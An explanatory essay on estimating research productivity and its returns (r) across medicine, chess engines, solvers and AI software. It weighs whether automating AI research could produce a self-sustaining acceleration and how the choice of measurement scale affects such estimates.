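For all cancers, the annual number of years saved nearly tripled between 1975 and 2006. The number of papers grew only slightly faster, so research productivity was almost constant if effort is measured in papers, but it fell nearly fivefold if effort is measured in trials. For breast cancer and heart disease, research productivity fell a lot by both measures, but the fall per trial was still three to five times the fall per paper.

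Research productivity for both cancer measures rose until the mid-1980s, then fell. Cancer mortality declined slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Years of life saved peaked around 1990 at more than 100 per 1,000 people, then dropped to about 60 in the 2000s. In 1985, each paper reporting a cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, compared with just over one in 2006. For breast cancer, the number fell from around 16 years to less than one.

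A constant β above 0 can't produce this pattern, because research productivity would fall from the start. Perhaps β was temporarily negative because early discoveries made later ones easier. Or research from the 1970s may have taken a decade to reach patients, or screening may have improved measured survival. Bloom and colleagues suggest that, at least in some fields, ideas may get easier to find at first and harder later. An economist with data only for 1975 to 1985 could easily have concluded that cancer research was becoming more productive. Data on AI research could mislead in the same way, since a short series from a young field could end before productivity peaks.

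### When publishing habits change

Counting papers as research effort works only if each paper represents about the same amount of research over time. Durvasula and colleagues argue that this stopped being true in medicine, and that PubMed's "clinical trial" label is too unreliable to solve the problem. The label covers many papers that only discuss trials, including reviews of earlier studies. The number of papers with the label also fell from 19,937 in 2005 to 7,518 in 2006, apparently because the library began using more specific labels. The cancer calculation ends in 2006, so if the labeling change affected the cancer count, it would have made effort look too low in the final year and the fall in research productivity look too small.

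To get a better count, Durvasula and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 label many papers, then used those labels to train smaller open-source language models to recognise drug trials in humans. The trained models found about 152,000 published trials from 2010 to 2022. In a test on hand-labelled papers, about 82% of those the models identified as trials actually were.

The number of trials hardly changed over the period. The number of other medical papers, which Durvasula and colleagues define as papers that cite trials, nearly doubled. Much of that increase came from China, where output more than tripled between 2013 and 2019. Reviews of existing research increased by 30 to 109 percent, depending on how one identifies them. Among senior scientists, the median number of papers per year rose from three to five, while the median number of citations to those papers from leading journals fell from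 three to one.

Durvasula and colleagues attribute the difference to cost and incentives. Scientists, physicians and even medical students face pressure to publish. A review costs at most about $150,000, while a clinical trial can cost more than $20 million and requires eligible patients and regulatory oversight. A researcher who wants more publications can therefore produce reviews much more easily than trials.

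They find no support for the claim that medical research productivity has fallen since 2010. This doesn't overturn the cancer results, which end four years before their data begin. They chose 2010 because earlier changes in disclosure rules would have made older counts hard to compare. They also assume, as Bloom and colleagues did, that health kept improving at a steady pace. If improvement slowed while the number of trials stayed flat, research productivity fell.

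Effort could also rise elsewhere while the number of trials stays flat. If scientists had to do twice as much laboratory work to find each drug worth testing, for example, research productivity would fall. Durvasula and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out changes in basic research or in costs. Their study is strong evidence against using the number of papers to measure effort, but much weaker evidence that research productivity stayed constant.

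The same problem arises when someone estimates AI research effort by counting machine-learning papers. If algorithmic efficiency improves by 40 percent a year and the number of papers grows by 20 percent, r appears to be 2. But if half of the growth in papers comes from researchers splitting the same work into more papers, effort grew by only 10 percent and r is 4. The error can also go the other way, because if a company keeps doing research but stops publishing it, the number of papers understates the growth of effort and r looks too high.

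Counting authors instead of papers removes the first of these errors, because someone who writes five papers counts only once. But it treats a student who writes one paper and leaves the field the same as a full-time researcher. Such brief careers became more common in medicine. Among the first-listed authors of papers citing trials, who are usually junior scientists, the chance of publishing again the next year fell from about 15 percent in 2013 to 8 percent in 2019. If this also happened in machine learning, the number of authors would grow faster than the amount of research they do, and the estimate of r would be too low. An author count also misses people whose employers don't publish their work.

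## How the method has been applied to AI software

Most studies of AI software measure research effort by counting authors, because AI companies publish little about how much research they do. An early example is Tamay Besiroglu's master's thesis, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), which compared progress in machine learning with research effort. According to the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, Besiroglu counted the different authors who published on a topic and used 56 measures of progress in computer vision, the study of programs that interpret images.

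Performance measures are awkward to use as A in the idea production function because the same progress can be described in ways that lead to very different values of β. If a program's accuracy at labelling photographs rises from 90 to 95 percent, its accuracy has grown by less than 6 percent, but its error rate has halved. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) suggest choosing the version of A that would eventually grow at a steady percentage rate if research effort did too. They use various kinds of efficiency in their own software cases.

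### Computer chess

Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program that programmers have updated frequently since 2013. Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, which rise as they win more games. Making Stockfish run twice as fast adds about 99 Elo points, so Erdil and colleagues count every 99 points gained through better software as a doubling of efficiency. They measure research effort by the number of tests that the developers complete each day on Fishtest, a shared network for trying out changes to the program.

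Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.4. But when Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole idea production function to 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength, they got a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 for r.

The two answers come from the same data. They differ because, by the fitted values, Stockfish was far from a balanced growth path. With r at 0.83 and effort growing at 23 percent a year, balanced growth would be 19 percent a year, and Stockfish was improving almost three times as fast. The equation for the growth rate of g_A then gives

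0.39 × 23% − 0.48 × 55% ≈ −17%

so the pace of improvement should have been slowing by about 17 percent a year. A simple ratio treats this temporary speed as permanent. The lower β is, the longer such a slowdown takes, so even a decade of data can give a misleading ratio.

The lower estimate isn't significantly below 1, since the gap is only a little more than one standard error. There is reasonable evidence that testing has some effect on progress, because a model in which it has no effect fits significantly worse (p = 0.004). But when Erdil and colleagues fitted both models to the first 80 percent of the data and used them to predict the rest, the model that included research effort did only slightly better. Some of the progress also came in one jump in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to evaluate positions.

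Erdil and colleagues also worry that cause and effect may run the other way, with people running more tests when the program is improving quickly. They found no good way to correct for this. Each test is an experiment that takes computing power, so their r describes the returns to more testing. The returns to more programmers could be different.

### Four other kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for the average pace of progress in each of four other fields. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition program to a given standard halved every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. In reinforcement learning, the amount of experience a system needed halved every 11 months between 2015 and 2019.

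The other two fields are not AI in the modern sense. SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, doubled in efficiency about every two years from 1997 to 2018. Linear programming solvers, which businesses use for problems such as allocating limited resources, became nine times as efficient between 1998 and 2018. For all four fields, the measure of effort is the number of different authors in OpenAlex, a database of academic papers.

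A single growth rate can't determine both λ and β, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian statistics. They started with a 90 percent range for r of 0.03 to 37.5 and worked out which values of λ and β could plausibly have produced the observed progress. The resulting median r was 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 3.5 for SAT solvers and 1.1 for linear programming. SAT solvers were the only case in which the whole 90 percent range, from 1.3 to 6.9, was above 1.

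SAT solvers have the highest r, even though they improved much more slowly than image recognition, because the number of authors in the field also grew much more slowly. The simple ratios of growth rates that Erdil and colleagues also report imply that the number of authors nearly doubled every year in computer vision but grew by only about 9 percent a year for SAT solvers.

The computer vision count includes only papers that OpenAlex labels as both computer vision and deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks), which was a small field in 2012. An experienced vision researcher who switched to deep learning in 2014 would therefore be counted as new effort. If the relevant number of researchers grew by 30 percent a year, the simple ratio would be about 3.5 instead of 1.45. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to this choice, and say they had too little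 data to choose in a more principled way.

The SAT figure has a weakness on the output side too. It comes from a study that found better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this finding with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware, so software progress may have been faster than they estimated.

They call all four results tentative because there is too little data to check whether the idea production function fits these fields. The AI results are now mostly of historical interest. The reinforcement learning data end in 2019 and the computer vision data in 2022, and neither series covers the large language models at the centre of AI research today.

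### From returns to the speed of an acceleration

In 2025, several researchers studied what would happen if AI systems took over the research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, considered whether automated research could cause a dramatic acceleration through better software alone. Cunningham and colleagues base their view that β is not negative for software on this study and the one by Erdil and colleagues. They are more doubtful about attempts, including Eth and Davidson's, to specify exactly how human researchers, AI systems and compute combine to produce progress. That depends on how much more a smarter researcher achieves and how AI systems differ from people, both of which they think are poorly understood.

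Davidson and Houlden (2025) turned to the speed and size of an acceleration in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* An estimate of r isn't enough to determine the speed, which depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes academics and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, give a worked example in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They take their numbers from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 estimated r for three subfields of AI research, again using author counts. The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent ranges were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and the first two include values at which progress would slow down.

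Averaged over the three subfields, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. If AI systems do all the research and their effective number rises in proportion to A, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume that the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the doubling time for AI training efficiency. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months in total, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

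A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since duplicated work should push λ below 1. But the data hardly constrain it. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues found a 90 percent range for λ of 0.3 to 6.0.

If r stays the same, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 increases the time the tenfold speed-up takes from about 23 months to about 44 months. The estimate of a year and a half is therefore much less certain than the estimate of r it is based on, even if r stays above 1.

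### The September 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. They take output growth from a 2024 study of language models, which found that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. This is a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10.

They divide research effort into human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that help with the research. The growth of total effort is an average of the growth of these inputs, weighted by each one's share of research spending:

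g_S = (staff share × staff growth) + (experiment share × experiment growth) + (AI labour share × AI labour growth)

Staff numbers at leading companies had been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both staff and experimental compute tripled each year. They treat spending on AI labour as too small to matter in the period the efficiency estimate covers. The spending shares are mostly unknown, but if both inputs triple, so does their average, whatever the weights. The result is

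r = g_A / g_S = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

It would be easy to read too much into this. An r of exactly 1 is the result of rounding two uncertain growth rates to the same number, and Cunningham and colleagues give no range around it. They do list other estimates of g_A. If effort still triples each year, these change r as follows:

| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | r |
|---|---|---|
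| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | Initial training (the figure they use) | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development (2026 estimate) | 2.10 |

The estimate of effort matters less to r, at least for the period they consider. If staff numbers only doubled each year, staff made up a third of spending and experimental compute grew 3.3-fold, r would be 1.07. But effort has probably grown faster since then. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding assistants internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Combining the 2026 estimate of efficiency growth with the older estimate of effort growth could therefore overstate r.

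Whether progress accelerates also depends on the two elasticities that multiply r in Cunningham and colleagues' condition: how strongly research effort responds to capabilities, and how strongly capabilities respond to algorithmic efficiency. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI models' results on many tests on a single scale. They estimate the second elasticity from the relationship between models' scores and training compute, assuming that doubling efficiency raises capabilities as much as doubling compute. Their estimate is 6.5, which means that doubling either one adds about 4.5 index points.

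If r is 1, the condition holds when each additional index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. This is because a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, and 4.5 increases of about 15 percent roughly double research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7. On these figures, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research more than 15 percent more productive.

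Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence about how much research effort rises with each point, so they make a rough calculation. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff have more recently reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below 15 percent.

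Multiplying r by the two elasticities gives about 0.56, below the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration. Each doubling of efficiency would bring only about 48 percent more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating in this way.

The 9 percent figure is likely to be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think staff very probably overestimated their own productivity gains, and faster engineering doesn't raise total research effort proportionally. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which is only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points. The 9 percent calculation also mixes two models, because the fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview while the 16 points are for Claude Opus 4.8.

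On the other hand, 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the most recent gains may have been larger. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average would be the same, but the latest gains would be about 17 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

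They also suggest a second way to estimate the response of research effort, by multiplying AI labour's share of research spending by how much a gain in capability is worth compared with running more copies of the same system. They put the latter at 0.15 to 0.3 on the scale of the index. Even at 0.3, AI labour would have to account for about half of all research spending to reach the threshold of 15 percent. At 0.15, the response would fall just short even if companies spent their entire research budgets on AI labour. This is weak evidence, since the range combines two older studies of different tasks and models, and the companies have not published the spending share. But it suggests that the loop could strengthen considerably as companies spend more of their budgets on AI labour.

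The conclusion also depends on r. At 9 percent per point, the loop would become self-sustaining if r were about 1.8 instead of 1. That is within the range of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which go up to 1.9. If the real productivity gain were twofold, r would have to be about 3.6.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Software and period | Progress measured by | Effort measured by | Method | r |
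|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Stockfish, from 2013 | Efficiency implied by Elo rating | Tests per day | Fit to the full equation | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Training efficiency | Authors | Bayesian | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Experience needed | Authors | Bayesian | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
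| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Efficiency of solvers | Authors | Bayesian | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Efficiency of solvers | Authors | Bayesian | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Three subfields of AI, historical data | Training efficiency | Authors | Bayesian | 1.2 to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.2 across all three) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Leading AI companies, mostly before 2025 | Training efficiency | Staff and experimental compute | Ratio of growth rates | 1.0 (no range given) |

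The brackets show 90 percent ranges, which are wide mainly because there is so little data. More frequent measurements of efficiency would narrow them. Some of the variation between estimates may also be real, since there is no reason SAT solvers and image recognition should have the same r.

Other differences come from definitions, so more data of the same kind would not remove them. Cunningham and colleagues count both staff and experimental compute as effort, so their r describes what happens when both grow. Chan and colleagues consider the case where only labour grows and the stock of chips stays about the same, and they point out that r is lower in that case. If staff account for a third of research spending, an r of 1 for all inputs together corresponds to about 0.33 for staff alone. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this when they model how research effort responds to capabilities,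 but comparing their r of 1 directly with the simple threshold would overstate the case for acceleration.

The definition of A matters just as much. Existing estimates for AI define A as training efficiency, and nobody knows whether r would be similar for the compute needed to run a system. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of getting a given level of performance from a language model fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of this decline. If it had all come from software, even a 9-fold decline would give an r of 2 when research effort triples each year.

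Chan and colleagues list other reasons why r could be higher or lower than the estimates. The estimates could be too low because most cover only a model's initial training and leave out later improvements, such as further training or software that helps the model use tools. They could be too high because researchers had rapidly growing amounts of compute, and some of the measured progress may have depended on it. Author counts could cause errors in either direction. Leaving out a neighbouring field doesn't bias the estimate if that field's workforce grows at the same rate as the workforce counted, but makes the estimate too high if it grows faster.

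Chan and colleagues are more optimistic than Cunningham and colleagues, concluding that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. However, Chan and colleagues assume that AI systems already do all the research and that research effort rises in proportion to A, while Cunningham and colleagues ask about the present, when people still do much of the work. The averages from Ho and Whitfill imply an r of about 1.39, which is above the threshold of 1 under full automation. Multiplying r by the strength of today's weaker feedback gives only about 0.78. Both conclusions can therefore be right, and which one applies depends on how much of the research AI systems can do.

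Full automation would also create conditions far outside those in which economists have tested the equation. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least two million researchers on its existing chips, if expert-level AI systems cost about as much to run as today's. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers, so the workforce could grow hundreds of times larger in a short period, whereas American research effort took about seventy years to grow 23-fold. Some research problems have to be solved one after another, and an r estimated from gradual growth is weak evidence of how much such a sudden increase would help.

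## Treating steady percentage growth as a steady flow of ideas

The estimates of r so far all measure progress in percentages. Transistor counts grew by 35 percent a year, for example, and algorithmic efficiency tripled. But progress can also be measured in absolute amounts, such as the number of transistors a chip gains each year or the number of extra bushels an acre produces. Some research looks far more productive when measured this way, so critics have asked whether ideas are really getting harder to find or only seem to be because economists measure progress in percentages.

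### The size of an idea

Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that ideas are hard to measure. They follow earlier growth models and define an idea as something that improves a technology by a constant percentage, on average. A 1 percent gain is half a bushel on a yield of 50 bushels and a bushel and a half on a yield of 150, but each gain counts as one idea. A steady flow of ideas therefore produces steady percentage growth by definition.

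"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines a steady flow of ideas as steady percentage growth. The paper notes that patent statistics for most of the twentieth century are consistent with this definition, but still calls it a convenience. It says that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

That is a narrower question than whether ideas are getting harder to find, and Bloom and colleagues have sometimes conflated the two. Guzey and colleagues point to a magazine article for managers in which Bloom and colleagues wrote that "unique, original, and untapped ideas" were becoming more expensive to find. The study by Bloom and colleagues doesn't count ideas in that everyday sense, so it can't support the claim.

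In *Should-Read*, a short blog post about the working paper, DeLong (2017) accepted that progress was getting harder by the paper's measure, which compares the number of researchers with the logarithm of technology, but asked why that should be the benchmark. He added that innovations now do less for people's well-being because people are so much richer, and saw no reason to be surprised. This second point arguably supports measuring progress in percentages, because if an extra $1,000 means less to a rich person than to a poor one, a percentage gain may be a better guide to what progress is worth than an absolute gain.

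The best defence of the definition is that it matches the hypothesis Bloom and colleagues set out to test: that a constant number of researchers can sustain constant percentage growth. Testing that requires comparing the number of researchers with percentage growth, whatever an idea really is.

Guzey and colleagues accept this, and illustrate the difference with an invented example in which a fixed number of researchers raise wheat yields from 100 bushels an acre, and growth slows from 3 percent a year to 2 percent over forty years. Research productivity has fallen by a third. But because yields are much higher, the annual gain has risen from 3 bushels an acre to 5.4, so each researcher adds 80 percent more wheat than before. Both calculations are correct, but only the first, which uses percentage growth, tests the theory.

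In a 2021 reply published with Guzey and colleagues' essay, Bloom and his coauthors say that ideas have no natural unit. They chose exponential growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards. They argue that their conclusion is stronger if some technologies grow only linearly while research effort grows exponentially. This holds for exponential growth, but it doesn't justify the broader claim about ideas.

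### When each researcher adds the same amount

Multiplying both sides of the idea production function by A gives the absolute gain in technology each year:

annual gain in A = α · S^λ · A^(1 − β)

If λ and β are both 1, A drops out of the right-hand side and the annual gain is α · S. Each researcher adds the same amount every year, however advanced the technology becomes. But research productivity, α/A, halves every time A doubles. If 100 researchers add 2 units a year, they produce 2 percent growth when A is 100 and 1 percent growth when A is 200.

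Constant absolute gains per researcher therefore correspond to an r of 1, which is the threshold for acceleration when better software supplies research effort one for one. At that threshold, research productivity falls even though each researcher's absolute gain stays the same. If β is between 0 and 1, each researcher's absolute gain grows over time while the percentage gain shrinks. Both fall only if β is above 1.

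The absolute gain per researcher is research productivity multiplied by A, so switching to absolute gains makes a big difference only if A has risen a lot.

Measuring gains in bushels instead of percentages makes little difference for corn. Research productivity in corn seeds, measured by percentage growth, fell 52-fold between 1969 and 2009. Yields rose only about 1.7-fold, so the gain in bushels per researcher still fell about 30-fold. For the American economy, the same calculation reduces a 41-fold fall to about 14-fold, because TFP roughly tripled.

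For chips, measuring absolute growth instead of percentage growth reverses the result. Guzey and colleagues calculate that chips were gaining transistors about 1.2 million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971. Each researcher was therefore adding about 64,000 times as many transistors, even though research productivity based on percentage growth had fallen 18-fold.

These two descriptions of chip research imply the same β of about 0.2, even though they sound contradictory. An economist who measures absolute gains instead of percentage gains estimates the exponent 1 − β instead of −β, but gets the same β. The objection that percentages are an arbitrary benchmark therefore applies to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but it doesn't affect r.

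Bloom and colleagues themselves use absolute gains for life expectancy, because it has risen along a fairly straight line. This changes the hypothesis, since β is 1, not 0, if a constant number of researchers adds a constant number of years, but it hardly changes the numbers. Life expectancy was already about 72 years in 1973, and at 1.8 years per decade it rises by less than a tenth over the three decades of the cancer study. Using percentages would therefore make each measured fall in research productivity for cancer less than a tenth larger.

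Crop yields also rose along roughly straight lines, so Guzey and colleagues' charge of inconsistency is fair. But the corn figures show that the inconsistency doesn't undermine the main finding for crops.

Guzey and colleagues also question whether life expectancy follows a straight line. It rose by 0.38 years per year between 1900 and 1949 but only 0.18 between 1950 and 2010. Because the risk of dying rises steeply with age, they suggest that each extra year of life may take more ideas than the last. If so, a steady rise in life expectancy could come from a rapidly growing number of ideas. We can't tell from life expectancy alone, because a growing flow of small ideas and a steady flow of larger ones can produce the same curve.

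### Additive growth

*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) argues that TFP grows by constant amounts instead of constant percentages. If American TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it rises by about 0.0245 each year. That is growth of 2.45 percent in the first year, but only about 1.2 percent after about forty years, when TFP has doubled. On this view, the United States has had no productivity slowdown. TFP has kept rising along a straight line, which looks like a slowdown to anyone expecting constant percentage growth.

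Philippon tests this by imagining two forecasters in 1983 who have data going back to 1947. One fits a straight line and the other an exponential curve. Both match the earlier data about equally well, but the straight line predicts the years from 1984 to 2019 much better. He then repeats the exercise with American data from 1890 to 2019, letting each forecaster update the trend every year. The exponential model's typical errors are about 25 percent larger than the straight-line model's for forecasts ten years ahead, and 44 to 61 percent larger for forecasts twenty years ahead. The straight-line model also does better in all 23 countries with data for that period.

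This is strong evidence about the shape of TFP growth in the twentieth century, and the blog The Roots of Progress also finds it compelling. Over longer periods, however, the annual step has itself grown. Philippon finds one break in the American data, around 1930, and two in earlier British data, one between 1650 and 1700 and one around 1830. He links these breaks to major technologies such as electricity. A straight line can therefore forecast TFP well for decades and then fail badly when another such technology arrives.

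The result also depends partly on how one measures TFP. The straight line fits best when TFP includes gains from a better-educated workforce. When Philippon removes those gains, the annual increases seem to shrink slightly over time, although the trend isn't statistically significant. He warns that growth could slow if the educational gains of the twentieth century can't be repeated.

Philippon also argues that exponential growth has implausible consequences. If the American productivity boom of the 1930s had happened twenty years earlier, GDP today would be about twice as high in the exponential model, but only about 15 percent higher in the additive model. This counts against a β of 0, where an early advance raises technology by the same percentage forever. Bloom and colleagues also reject a β of 0, so Philippon's argument supports them on this point.

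If TFP growth is additive, each researcher adds less to TFP over time, because a growing number of researchers produces the same annual gain. At the long-run average of 4.3 percent a year, research effort would have grown about 13-fold between 1950 and 2010, so the gain per researcher would have fallen to about one-thirteenth of its 1950 level.

Philippon recognises that a growing research workforce is a problem for his model, as it is for other models. One solution is to assume that researchers spread across a growing number of products. Another is to assume that TFP depends on the logarithm of knowledge. If each researcher adds the same amount to knowledge and the workforce grows at a steady rate, knowledge eventually grows at that rate too, and its logarithm rises by a constant amount each year. In this version β keeps rising as TFP rises, so no single value of r describes the economy.

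But a constant β can also produce something close to a straight line if research effort grows more slowly over time, and the American data fit that explanation fairly well. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, effort grew by about 5.2 percent a year from the 1930s to the 1980s, then by about 2.7 percent a year up to the 2000s. When a technology rises by constant amounts, its percentage growth rate falls at the rate g_A. With λ at 1, the equation for the growth rate of g_A then becomes −g_A = g_S − β · g_A, which gives:

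r = 1/β = g_A / (g_A + g_S)

If TFP follows Philippon's straight line, it was growing by about 1.9 percent a year in 1960 and 1.1 percent in 1995. Combining these rates with the two growth rates for effort gives an r of about 0.26 in 1960 and 0.30 in 1995. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over decades, but additive growth doesn't seem to be a reason to abandon the usual estimate of about 0.3.

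Philippon concludes that Moore's law is "probably better than linear but worse than exponential." In the idea production function with constant research effort, growth is better than linear when β is below 1 and worse than exponential when β is above 0. The estimate for chips is 0.2, which meets both conditions. Philippon finds it hard to think of technologies outside computer manufacturing that fit the exponential model.

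### How the choice of scale changes r

Switching from percentage to absolute gains leaves r unchanged, but changing the scale of the technology itself does not. Suppose one economist measures a technology as A and another measures it as B = A^k, where k is a positive constant. If k is 2, for example, B quadruples whenever A doubles. The growth rate of B is always k times the growth rate of A:

g_B = k · g_A = kα · S^λ · A^(−β)

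Since A = B^(1/k), the second economist's idea production function is:

g_B = kα · S^λ · B^(−β/k)

The exponent λ is the same, but β has become β/k. The second economist's r is therefore:

r_B = λ / (β/k) = k · (λ/β) = k · r_A

The research is the same, and so is the measured fall in research productivity, because the growth rate is k times as high in every year.

For example, halving the width of each transistor on a chip lets about four times as many fit in the same area, so the transistor count rises with the square of how finely engineers can make them. If r is 5.1 for the count, it is only about 2.6 for fineness, but research productivity falls 18-fold on both measures.

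Economists also commonly measure TFP in two ways, treating technology as multiplying either all of output or only the contribution of labour. If capital's exponent in the production function is 0.3, as in Philippon's main data, the second measure equals the first raised to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Switching from the first measure to the second raises the r for the American economy from 0.29 to 0.42.

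Comparisons of r across technologies need care, because part of the gap in r between chips and the whole economy may come from the units. A 1 percent increase in transistor count is a very different achievement from a 1 percent increase in TFP.

The same problem affects the threshold for acceleration. Growth accelerates if r · θ is above 1, where θ is the percentage rise in research effort that follows from a 1 percent rise in A. A 1 percent rise in B represents a 1/k percent rise in A, so measuring the technology as B multiplies r by k but divides θ by k, leaving their product unchanged.

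For example, if r is 0.8 and θ is 1, growth slows. Squaring the measure of A raises r to 1.6, which would be enough for acceleration if θ were still 1. But doubling the squared measure raises research effort by only 41 percent, so θ falls to 0.5 and the product is still 0.8. The threshold for r is therefore 1/θ, which equals 1 only if A is in units that convert one for one into research effort.

### Efficiency and capability scores for AI

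AI capability has no clear unit, unlike algorithmic efficiency. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, so each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points.

This makes it easy to get almost any value of r. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues that gave an r of 1, algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which adds about 7 points to the index. For a model that scores 150, 7 points is less than 5 percent growth, and dividing that by the growth of research effort gives an r of about 0.04. If Epoch AI added 100 points to every model's score, r would fall to about 0.03, even though the models hadn't changed.

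Cunningham and colleagues instead define capability as e raised to the power of the index score. Each extra point multiplies capability by about 2.7, and a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 percent. Using this measure as A would give an r of 6.5. The same year of progress can therefore give an r of 0.04, 1 or 6.5, depending on the scale.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring r on algorithmic efficiency and multiplying it by the two elasticities that complete the feedback loop. The table shows what happens to their rough estimate under other definitions of capability. "Effective compute" is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

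| Definition of capability | Rise in capability from 1% more efficiency | Rise in research effort from 1% more capability | Product when r is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(score) | 6.5% | 0.087% | 0.56 |
| e^(score/10) | 0.65% | 0.87% | 0.56 |
| e^(score/6.5), which is proportional to effective compute | 1% | 0.56% | 0.56 |

If capability is measured on a scale where it rises more for each gain in efficiency, each percentage rise in capability adds less to research. The two changes cancel exactly, leaving only how much research effort rises when efficiency improves. The strength of the loop therefore doesn't depend on how capability is scaled, as Cunningham and colleagues note. It doesn't depend on the scale of efficiency either. Using the square of efficiency, for example, would double r and halve the response of capability.

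The cancellation works only if both responses use the same definition of capability. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues give a range of 0.15 to 0.3 for the value of better AI researchers compared with more copies of them. This range applies to the first row of the table, so combining it with the response of 1 in the third row would understate the feedback by a factor of 6.5.

The scale used to measure capability still matters for judging whether capability itself is accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues add a term for how the response of capability to efficiency changes as efficiency rises. They define capability as e^(score) and think the term is close to zero, because scores have risen in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. If they instead measured percentage growth in the score itself, the term would be negative, because a 7-point gain is a smaller percentage of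 a higher score.

Equal steps in the index correspond to equal percentage gains in effective compute, so a straight line on a plot of the scores represents exponential growth, even though it may look additive, like Philippon's TFP. With training compute fixed, the number of points gained per year rises only if the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is rising.

But changing the scale can't correct an error in the measurement. The figure of 6.5 is right only if better algorithms have the same effect on scores as more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent algorithmic progress has helped large models more than small ones. If that's right, the two effects could differ, which would make the estimate of 0.56 wrong on every scale in the table.

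## Converting research spending into effective researchers

Measuring the growth rate of research effort, the other term in the ratio r, also requires a unit of effort. Companies and governments mostly record research in dollars, but a dollar buys less research as prices and pay rise. Economists therefore divide spending by a deflator, which is a price or wage index. For chips, crops and the American economy, Bloom and colleagues use the pay of highly educated workers as the deflator and call the result the effective number of researchers. If a laboratory's budget grows from $10 million to $40 million while average pay doubles from $50,000 to $100,000, its effective number of researchers only doubles, from 200 to 400.

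The number of effective researchers differs from the headcount. Research budgets also pay for equipment and materials, as the OECD points out in a discussion of the study, so a laboratory that pays 100 scientists the average wage and spends the same amount on equipment counts as 200 effective researchers.

If the deflator grows too slowly, effort appears to grow too fast, which makes β too high and r too low. A deflator that grows too fast has the opposite effect.

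### Research that also buys equipment

Dividing by a wage makes obvious sense if researchers' pay is the only cost. Bloom and colleagues argue that it also works when research uses equipment and materials, in what economists call a "lab equipment" model. Suppose research uses up ordinary output, and every unit of output spent on research adds the same amount to technology:

annual gain in A = α · R

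Here R is the quantity of output that goes to research. Total output Y depends on the capital stock K, the workforce L and technology:

Y = K^θ · (A · L)^(1−θ)

Dividing both sides by Y^θ and rearranging gives Y = (K/Y)^(θ/(1−θ)) · A · L. If research takes a share s of output, then R = s · Y. Substituting this into the first equation and dividing by A gives:

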